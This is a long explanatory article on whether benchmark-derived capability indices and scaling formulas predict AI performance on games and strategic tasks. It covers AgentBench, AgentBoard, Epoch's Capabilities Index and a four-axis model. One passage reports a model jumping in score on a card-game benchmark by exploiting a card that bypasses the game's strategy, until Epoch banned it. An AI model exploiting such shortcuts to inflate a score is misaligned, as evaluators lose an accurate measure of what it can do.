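| Standard benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
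| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |

Programming has the largest weight for both collections. General knowledge comes second for AgentBench and mathematics for AgentBoard, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the heavier planning in AgentBoard's tasks. The regression estimates only three coefficients, one per component, and the seven benchmark weights are calculated from these, so they are not separate estimates. A negative weight on school science therefore doesn't mean that knowing science makes a worse agent.

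Ruan and colleagues conclude that their method accurately predicts the performance of the held-out models. Their published formulas can be checked for GPT-4 using OpenAI's reported GSM8K score of 92 percent. On AgentBench, the formula predicts an overall score of about 3.8, compared with an actual score of 4.01. (This assumes that Ruan and colleagues divided the overall score by ten to fit it between 0 and 1, which matches the weaker models.) On AgentBoard, it predicts a success rate of 40 to 42 percent, depending on the version of GPT-4, compared with an actual rate of 48 percent. The next-best model on AgentBoard succeeded only 26 percent of the time, so the formula predicted most of GPT-4's lead.

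The evidence is still thin, because the held-out models provide only three test points (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). When Ruan and colleagues held out 20 percent of the models on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the strong models. They also found that two or three components predicted agent scores better than one, which would mean that agent scores depend on more than general capability. With so few test points, that comparison could easily have come out differently.

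### Games and planning inside the averages

Both collections contain games and planning problems, but Ruan and colleagues predicted only the averages. AgentBench has three environments that Liu and colleagues classify as games:

- **A digital card game.** The model commands a team of fish with different talents in turn-based battles against a simple program.
- **Lateral-thinking puzzles.** The model reconstructs a strange story by asking questions that a host answers with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant".
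- **Household tasks.** The model carries out instructions such as putting a pan on the dining table, in a text simulation of a house.

The other five environments involve operating a computer by typed commands, querying databases and a knowledge graph, and shopping and browsing on the web. AgentBoard's game group contains text adventures and four formal planning puzzles, including one about stacking blocks. Of all these tasks, only the card game has a result that depends on what another player does.

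The card game has little influence on AgentBench's overall score. Liu and colleagues divide a model's score in each of the eight environments by the average over all models, then average the results. A model with the average card game score of 12 points gains only 0.125 from it, while overall scores range from 0.03 to 4.01. A formula could therefore predict the overall score well and still be badly wrong about the card game.

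Both collections have published results for each task, so we can compare each game with the rest of its collection. The table gives the correlation between models' scores on one task and their average on all the other tasks, first for all models and then without the four strongest. For AgentBoard, it uses the *progress rate*, the fraction of the way to the goal that a model got, because 13 of the 19 models never finished a text adventure.

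| Task | Collection | All models | Without the four strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game against an opponent | AgentBench | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | AgentBench | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Household tasks | AgentBench | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Text adventures | AgentBoard | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Formal planning puzzles | AgentBoard | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Scores on the formal planning puzzles and household tasks correlate strongly with scores on the rest of their collections, even among the weaker models. The card game's correlation with the rest of its collection is 0.82 over all 27 models, but only because GPT-4, two versions of Claude and GPT-3.5 are best at nearly everything, including the card game. Among the other 23 models the correlation is 0.23, the lowest of the eight environments. For example, Llama-2 13B scores 26.4 in the card game, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scores 3.0 despite an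 overall score more than twice as high.

This is weak evidence of a separate strategic ability. Thirteen of the 27 models score 0.3 or less in the card game, each model played only 20 test matches, and 38.5 percent of all matches ended because a model gave its move in the wrong format. These scores mostly measure whether a model can follow the game's long instructions at all. The correlation might be much higher among models that can all play competently.

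Training on code improves results in the formal planning puzzles and worsens them in the card game. CodeLlama is a version of Llama-2 that Meta trained further on code. At 13 billion parameters, it scores 0.45 on HumanEval, compared with 0.18 for Llama-2. Its progress rate in the planning puzzles is 9.3 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for Llama-2, but in the card game it scores 0 and Llama-2 scores 26.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure but may harm more general thinking. A formula that gives programming the largest weight will tend to misjudge such models in the card game, even if it predicts their average score well.

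### Whether the components are abilities

Components can predict scores well without corresponding to abilities. Kearns argues that the dominant component in both factor analyses and observational scaling laws is mostly a stand-in for model size rather than an ability. To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores cover 19 difficult reasoning and language subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

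Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches. Like a factor analysis, it gives each benchmark its own error term. Like a scaling law, it lets model size influence the abilities:

$$f_m = w \log n_m + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $f_m$ is the list of model $m$'s abilities, $n_m$ its number of parameters, and $\varepsilon_m$ the part of its abilities that size doesn't explain. Kearns also applied a logit-like transformation to the scores, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Parallel analysis suggested five factors for the original scores, so all the models have five.

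Kearns fitted four versions, with and without the transformation and with and without size. The transformation improved the fit, lowering the root-mean-square error of approximation from about 0.09 to between 0.06 and 0.07. Adding size to the transformed version made the fit slightly worse in absolute terms, with the comparative fit index falling from 0.984 to 0.978. But it improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better).

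In the plain factor analysis, one factor accounts for 72 percent of the common variance. In the full structured model, the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 percent. The transformed version without size gives almost the same percentages (41, 37 and 14), so the dominant factor split when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size changed little. This fits poorly with Kearns's conclusion that the general factor of Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for size. The five factors may also correlate with one another, and a general factor can reappear in those correlations, as it did in the invented six-benchmark example.

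Other results in the thesis suggest that model size is only part of the explanation. Size accounts for 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor of the plain analysis. When Kearns removed its effect from each subtask, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula in the previous section, a mean correlation of 0.48 among 19 subtasks still implies a first component with at least half of the variance. Parameter count is also a rough measure of how much training a model received, because models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. So the general dimension is more than parameter count, but it could still largely reflect the total investment in a model.

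Kearns then compared the three methods' predictions. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18 subtasks, used the weakest 80 percent of models to fit how those abilities relate to the held-out subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent. The table gives mean squared errors on the transformed scale. The last column excludes the Temporal sequences subtask, which all three methods predicted badly.

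| Method | Error on the weakest 80% | Error on the strongest 20% | Strongest 20%, without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities model | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Both methods that use other benchmark scores predict far better than size alone, which suggests that the components measure more than size. The structured model has a lower error than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and one subtask accounts for about 70 percent of it. So Kearns's more interpretable factors predict about as well as the components, but the test doesn't show that they are closer to real abilities.

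The subtasks with the worst predictions are the most relevant to strategic tasks. In Temporal sequences, a model must work out when a person could have done something from a schedule of where they were. In Web of lies, it must decide whether someone is telling the truth from a chain of statements about who lies. Both require a model to keep track of several dependent facts, and they have the largest errors for the structured model (5.9 and 4.8) and for the principal components (10.1 and 5.5). In the structured model, the third factor is mostly present in the largest models and loads on Temporal sequences and on tracking shuffled objects. If planning in games needs similar skills, formulas fitted on weaker models may fail to predict how the strongest models play. This is only a possibility, because all 19 subtasks are multiple-choice questions and none has an opponent.

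### Later work

Later work on scaling laws has mainly tried to improve the statistics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a 2024 method, which also uses a low-dimensional capability space, is hard to interpret and predicts poorly because it fits a separate coefficient for every pair of model family and benchmark. The paper proposes a more flexible way to model differences between families and the structure of individual benchmarks.

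*xbench* (2025), which tests agents on tasks from particular professions, describes research on scaling laws for agents as relatively scarce. It predicts that future gains will come more from designing agents' workflows and training them in real environments than from better underlying models. If so, formulas based on exam scores will become less reliable for agent tasks, since two agents built on the same model could perform very differently. GENSTRAT, a benchmark of generated strategy games, is closer to a test for strategic tasks because it predicts results in new games rather than an average over mixed tasks.

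## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the game benchmarks inside it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes each model with one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Ruan and colleagues used three. Epoch works from a mostly empty table of scores, while theirs was nearly complete. The index assumes a general factor, so being able to calculate it is no evidence that one exists. But Epoch has also run a principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a general factor, on the same kind of data. Epoch's battery contains several games, which the exam-style batteries lacked.

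### From sparse scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. They modelled the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (which becomes its index value), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Taking the logit of both sides gives Ruan and colleagues' equation with one capability dimension instead of three.

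The curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Testers usually apply the theory to single questions, but Ho and colleagues applied it to each benchmark's average score because results for single questions are often unavailable. As a side effect, splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index, so what the index mostly measures depends on the choice of benchmarks.

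Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The fit works despite the gaps because some models link benchmarks that have few other models in common. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, Llama 2 7B scored 17 percent on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and GPT-5 scored 87 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on the mock AIME. Scores from models like GPT-4 show how much harder the competition problems are, which lets the fit place all three models on one scale, with Llama 2 7B at 98, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

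The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching all capabilities and difficulties together does not change the predicted scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Two equally difficult benchmarks can differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

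A steep slope is not the same thing as a high loading, because the loading also depends on how far actual scores scatter around the curve. Ho and colleagues fitted the curves by least squares. Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit that also estimates this scatter, $\sigma_b$, for each benchmark. Near the middle of the curve, a benchmark's correlation with capability is about

$$\frac{\alpha_b s/4}{\sqrt{(\alpha_b s/4)^2 + \sigma_b^2}},$$

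where $s$ is the standard deviation of capability among the models. With $s = 10$ points and WeirdML's slope, a scatter of 10 percentage points gives a correlation of 0.89, and a scatter of 20 points gives 0.71.

A benchmark's influence on a model's index value also depends on how capable the model is. The influence is roughly proportional to $\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)/\sigma_b^2$, where $\mu$ is the model's expected score, so it is largest at 50 percent and approaches zero near 0 and 100 percent. A game that nearly every model fails therefore has almost no effect on the index. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an index value of 145, but only a third as much for a model at 120.

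In late 2026 the data covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes scores for 14 older ones from developers' reports. It uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort and rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

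### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues tested whether one number per model is enough by comparing predicted with actual scores. The average $R^2$ was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. People fit the scale even less well. Most score near 100 percent on ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. For this reason, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four.

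Epoch AI has also measured correlations between benchmarks without fitting a curve. *Benchmark scores are well correlated* covers 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. The median rank correlation is 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

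In a bifactor model, the categories add little. If every benchmark had the same loadings, correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 would imply a loading of 0.82 on the general factor and only 0.33 on the category factor. In the invented six-benchmark example, where the corresponding correlations were 0.5 and 0.8, the loadings were 0.71 and 0.55. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over a few dozen noisy pairs. Five models are very few for a rank correlation, and the wide range of release dates inflates the figures. Epoch had no category for games, so the study can't show whether games correlate more with one another than with exams.

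Each benchmark's correlation with the index itself looks even more impressive, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. As Epoch AI points out, this is partly circular, because every one of these benchmarks is an input to the index. The size of the effect depends on how many scores each model has. Suppose the index were a plain average of benchmarks that all correlate at 0.73, and consider also a game that correlates with none of them:

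| Scores per model | Ordinary benchmark, index includes it | Ordinary benchmark, index leaves it out | Unrelated game, index includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The circularity hardly matters for models with many scores, but it can make an unrelated game look moderately related to general capability when models barely meet the minimum of four scores.

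### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) drops the assumption of a single dimension. It kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's highest score across reasoning settings. It then converted the scores to logits and filled each gap in the table with an average from the five models with the most similar results, giving closer models more weight. Finally, it ran a principal component analysis on the completed table.

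The first component accounts for about half the variance. In a parallel analysis, it was far above the noise, the second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than random data could produce. Epoch lists only the largest weights in each component, enough to make up at least 80 percent of the total. The table shows some of these weights. A dash means that the weight was too small for Epoch's list, so it is at most 0.19 in the first component and between -0.26 and 0.26 in the second.

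| Benchmark | Task | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 | – |
| Aider polyglot | Programming in several languages | 0.29 | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 | – |
| BALROG | Video games | 0.27 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 0.23 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |
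| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | – | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | – | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | – | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building automated factories in a video game | – | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | – | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | – | −0.35 |

BALROG's weight in the first component is almost as large as those of the science and mathematics exams, and larger than SWE-bench Verified's. If Epoch standardised the scores, each benchmark's correlation with the component is proportional to its weight, so BALROG's correlation is about nine-tenths of GPQA's, and therefore at most about 0.9. This is the clearest sign so far that a game benchmark can follow the general factor.

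The Factorio benchmark, by contrast, has a weight of at most 0.19 in the first component, and in the second it groups with office work and computer use. If the two game benchmarks shared a strategic ability beyond general capability, some component should give both of them large weights with the same sign, and neither component does. But parallel analysis could hardly detect a cluster in a battery with only two games anyway, for the reason given earlier for two strategic tasks among exams.

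Factorio's low weight in the first component may also be due to its difficulty. It was one of the hardest benchmarks in the index at the time, and it is hard to rank models reliably when their scores cluster near zero.

The method for estimating missing scores also affects the general component. The analysis covers at least 18 benchmarks, so a model with the minimum of eight scores has at least ten estimated ones. Each estimate comes from models with similar scores on other benchmarks, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

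The five models that score highest on the second component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch concludes that Anthropic, which develops Claude, put more effort into agentic coding than into vision and advanced mathematics.

So scores on a group of benchmarks can correlate because one company trained for all of them, even if the benchmarks require unrelated skills. Similarly, if one developer trained its models heavily on games and negotiation, these tasks would form a cluster in the score matrix, and factor analysis alone could not show whether the cluster came from that training or from a natural strategic ability.

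### Games in the current index

Epoch's list includes four game benchmarks but no longer includes Factorio. FrontierMath, a single collection of hard mathematics problems, also has four entries. When a model has scores on both the old and new versions of a problem set, only the new score counts.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG | Plays six video games, from simple errands in a grid world to the dungeon game NetHack | Average progress through the games |
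| Chess Puzzles | Finds the best move in 100 chess positions | Share of correct moves |
| Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench) | Plays the opening of a card-based wilderness adventure ten times | Objectives reached out of 21, in the better of the last two games |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Finds the best move in 100 positions from an undisclosed variant of a well-known game | Share of correct moves |

*BALROG* (2024) combines existing game environments built for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. People without special training can solve the easiest tasks in seconds, while NetHack can take years to master. The other games are text adventures, a survival game, short NetHack tasks and a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, each task gets 5 to 25 attempts, and an attempt can take from dozens to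 thousands of moves. Epoch takes only the average over all games from the official leaderboard, so the weight of 0.27 applies to that average, and NetHack alone might have a quite different weight.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses newly generated positions so that models could not have memorised them. A program played six random moves for each side and then let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength searched the finished game for positions with a single best move that the weaker player had missed. The program discarded positions in which the best move captured an undefended or more valuable piece. The model receives each position as a line of text.

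Epoch describes the puzzles as a light version of video game benchmarks that plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning. They are hard for people too. Five players rated from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 puzzles, and the best two got 75 percent right. One of those two was rated 2035, while a player rated 2265 got half right. Luck alone moves a score by about 11 percentage points either way on 20 puzzles, and by about five on the 100 puzzles that models answer. This noise limits how strongly the benchmark can correlate with anything else.

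Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* benchmark (EBR-bench) requires the longest planning of the four. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and pursues objectives over five in-game days, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models get the rulebook and can take notes between games. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure and involves little spatial reasoning, so memorised strategies and weak vision should not decide the result.

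Even so, the scores depend on details of the setup. Models that play for this long must periodically compress their earlier context into a summary. In August 2026, Epoch reported that doing this earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. GPT-6 Astra then made a large jump in score by exploiting one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch banned the card to measure planning and learning more broadly, then reran Astra and three other recent models. Differences like these add to the benchmark's specific variance and have little to do with whether strategic ability is a single trait.

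A chart for EBR-bench plots each model's score against the index, with a line showing the score the index would predict. Models above the line play better than their general capability implies. Epoch AI also draws a curve for every benchmark in the index, so readers can judge by eye how closely a game's scores follow it, but *Methodology* gives numerical slopes only for WeirdML and ARC-AGI. For the four games, the only published number linking any of them to general capability is BALROG's weight from the 2025 analysis.

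A LessWrong post, *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* (2026), offers some independent evidence about chess. It started from Epoch's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks and kept the 27 benchmarks with enough overlap. It measured the distance between each pair as the average difference between the standardised scores of the models that took both. Three clustering methods all grouped Chess Puzzles with SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, a website-building contest and two benchmarks of professional work. They put the mathematics competitions in another group.

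The author suggests that chess and agentic work both depend on thinking several steps ahead. That would fit the Factorio result, where a game also grouped with computer work. But many pairs of benchmarks share only a few models, and the author has little confidence in the clusters. The method also groups benchmarks by overall similarity, which depends partly on which models took them, and never removes general capability. It therefore can't show that chess and office work share anything beyond the general factor.

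All four games test planning, but none has an opponent who adapts to the model. In the puzzles the model makes a single move, and in the other games it plays alone in a programmed world. None of the 59 benchmarks tests negotiation either.

DTBench comes closest to meeting the second half of the definition of a strategic task, that the result depends on what other agents do. A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created it to test reasoning about *Newcomb-like* problems, where an agent's decision is evidence of how similar agents, such as copies of itself, will behave. Epoch AI scores models on 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, where random guessing gets 40 percent, and excludes another 130 questions about the model's own attitudes. The scored questions are about strategic situations, but answering them does not require a model to bargain, bluff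 or respond to another player.

The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch excludes benchmarks with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where people choose the better of two websites. Head-to-head games and negotiations often produce the same kind of rating, which makes them hard to include. An analyst could convert these ratings into expected win rates against a fixed opponent, but the benchmark's difficulty would then depend on which opponent the analyst picked.

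### An index for one domain

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the difficulty and slope of each benchmark stay at their values from the general fit. Only the models' capabilities change, and Epoch chooses each one to minimise

$$\sum_{b \in \text{domain}} \Big(\sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]\big) - \text{observed score}_{m,b}\Big)^2,$$

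plus a small penalty that keeps the values from becoming extreme. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 again sit at 130 and 150. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model at 160. For cybersecurity, which the general index barely covers, Epoch first added 34 benchmarks and refitted everything with its older least-squares method.

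There is no index for games. The four game benchmarks would be enough to calculate one, since a model needs only two usable scores in a domain. The gap between a games index and the general index would show which models play better than expected from their general capability. It would not show whether the games share an ability, because in a plain average of four games, one unusually good result could produce the same gap. To find out, an analyst would have to check whether a model that does better than expected at chess also tends to do so in NetHack and Earthborne Rangers.

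Because the rescaling gives GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each a fixed score that is the same in every domain, the domain indices also can't show whether models have improved faster in one field than in another over the long run.

### One deep ability or many separate purchases

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which scores in chess, science and programming would move together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but developers invest in all of them at the same time because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but bargaining would improve along with mathematics in the deep world and lag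 in the contingent one until developers invested in it.

Epoch counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models the best at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. This spending isn't decisive evidence, because training on many specialised tasks could be how developers raise a general ability.

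A test by Ho and colleagues gives mild evidence against this. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They estimated models' capabilities separately from 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, when the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

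If developers trained each ability separately, one would expect a wider gap between general capability and scores on benchmarks they don't advertise. Developers advertise neither BALROG nor Factorio, and BALROG scores still follow general capability closely. But a developer can train on video games without publishing a BALROG score, so this evidence is weak too.

Results from the newer games have shifted quickly. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models hardly improved at Earthborne Rangers over repeated games. They wasted resources and tried few kinds of deck, and a strategy guide from Epoch helped them reach only two to three and a half more objectives. Epoch concluded that AI systems remained fairly limited by their training data, which supports the contingent view. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives when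 it had ten games to learn instead of two, and GPT-6 Astra scored above the median person on average. This progress doesn't settle whether the contingent view is right, because outsiders don't know whether developers had started to train on similar games.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes a more direct test: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure it has not leaked into training, and see whether it correlates with general capability. Epoch says this is difficult because nobody outside the AI companies knows what counts as unusual for a model, and because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

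Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a partial attempt at such a benchmark. Epoch keeps the game's name secret and publishes no example positions or transcripts, so developers can't easily prepare for it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) reported that models had improved at the puzzles, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on this game. This is evidence that some skill carries over, but it falls short of the proposed test. The puzzles may not be very unusual, because they share a format with Chess Puzzles and come from a variant of a well-known game. Also, rising scores show only that newer models do better, as they do on almost every benchmark. The proposed test is a correlation with an index that leaves the puzzles out, preferably among models of about the same age.

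## A four-axis model fitted to similar scores

Epoch's index gives every model one number. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* put people on the same scale by entering groups of them in the score matrix as if they were models, using scores from published studies. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people were rated as more capable than specialists with PhDs. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests that models used to do badly on, so they were rated highly, while people with advanced degrees had mostly taken difficult science exams.

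Missing scores caused part of the problem. When the lab assumed that the better-educated groups would get 100 percent on tests where average people got more than 90, most of the expert groups moved back above the average. For its main results, the lab used only real scores and dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for people, including ARC-AGI.

But one number per test-taker would not fit even complete data, because the benchmarks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. So in September 2026 the lab brought back the eight benchmarks and estimated four abilities for each test-taker.

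### Four abilities in one sum

Write $\theta_{ik}$ for ability $k$ of test-taker $i$, which can be a model or a group of people. The expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{ib} = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{ik} - d_b\Big), \qquad a_{bk} > 0.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score expected from guessing, which the lab set in advance. A test-taker whose weighted sum equals the difficulty scores halfway between the guessing floor and a perfect score, or 62.5 percent on a four-option exam. With one ability and no floor, the formula reduces to Epoch's.

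Each benchmark has four loadings $a_{bk}$, one per ability. They are slopes rather than correlations, so they can exceed 1. Because they are all positive, increasing any ability never lowers a score. That rules out a component like the one Epoch found, in which computer-use tasks have positive weights and vision tasks negative ones. A language model that is good at one and bad at the other must instead be rated high on one ability and low on another.

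The sum also lets a high ability make up for a low one. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and loadings of 1 on two abilities, a test-taker with abilities of 2 and −2 has the same expected score, 50 percent, as one with 0 and 0. The lab also tried multiplying a separate curve for each ability, so that a test-taker needs all of them at once. With difficulties of 0, the first test-taker would then get about 10.5 percent and the second 25 percent. That fit did not converge. A mixture of the two forms converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

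This limitation matters for games because better planning can't compensate for the badly formatted moves that ended many of AgentBench's card game matches.

Actual scores scatter around $\mu_{ib}$ according to a Beta distribution, a choice that the lab took from Epoch's Bayesian work. In the form that Epoch AI uses, a benchmark with noise level $\sigma_b$ has a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

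With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, the spread is 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent and 2 points around 99 percent, so the model treats scores near the top as very precise. The distribution also can't represent a score of exactly 100 percent, so the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower one. Three volunteers solved every puzzle in VPCT, which asks where a ball will fall, and the lab entered their score as 99.9 percent. The choice of substitute matters because 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1, while 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. Tim H (2026) reports the same weakness in Epoch's one-number index, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

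### The four axes

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. The table's last column lists the human groups with a score on at least one of those benchmarks.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Human groups with scores on them |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Average people, panels of average people, people with degrees in science or engineering |
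| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP (questions on hazardous biology and chemistry), GPQA science subsets, FrontierMath | Specialists, PhDs from other fields, teams of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | None |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI), BoolQ | Average people |

In GBAEval, a model writes a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the handheld console, from scratch in the programming language Rust. The model doesn't play any games. The benchmark runs its emulator alongside an established one, feeds both the same recorded button presses from real games, and compares the pictures frame by frame. The console has no source of randomness, so identical inputs should produce identical games. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says further tests check hardware behaviour and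 sound.

GBAEval, one of the three benchmarks behind the agentic axis, is a single task, and Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) warn in *Introducing GBA Eval* that its rankings don't necessarily reflect general ability in software engineering. The other two are Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of difficult changes to existing software. All three require long stretches of work, and none involves an opponent.

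The fourth axis may reflect release dates more than skills. Nobody has run a model released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely, and most of the models tested on them scored around 90 percent. The lab says that recent models' positions on the axis come from its assumptions rather than from data. A set of new games that only new models have played could produce an axis in the same way, even if the games share no skill.

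### What holds the axes in place

The score matrix is 6 percent full, compared with about 20 percent in the data of Ho and colleagues, partly because the lab treats each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker. The fit has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores.

A Bayesian fit explores the plausible values of all these quantities in random steps, and the lab started each fit ten or twelve times to see whether the runs ended up in the same place. With no further assumptions they did not. They settled on two different sets of axes, because many combinations of abilities and loadings explain such sparse scores about equally well. The lab then added two assumptions about order:

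- **Human groups.** Specialists are at least as good as educated non-specialists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The fit cannot break this rule, but the rule leaves the size of the gaps open.
- **Model families.** Each release in a series, such as the Claude Opus models, probably improves on the one before, and by more if more time has passed. The data can override this.

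With the human ordering alone, the runs still produced two sets of axes. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on one set. With three abilities instead of four, the runs split again, ten against two. The names of the axes therefore depend on an assumption about how models improve. That assumption also pushes a family's abilities up together, and a general factor would produce much the same pattern.

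*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* avoids this problem by fixing the dimensions in advance and annotating each question with the level it requires on each dimension. People can be placed on the same dimensions, but the paper's questions are text-only and include no agentic tasks.

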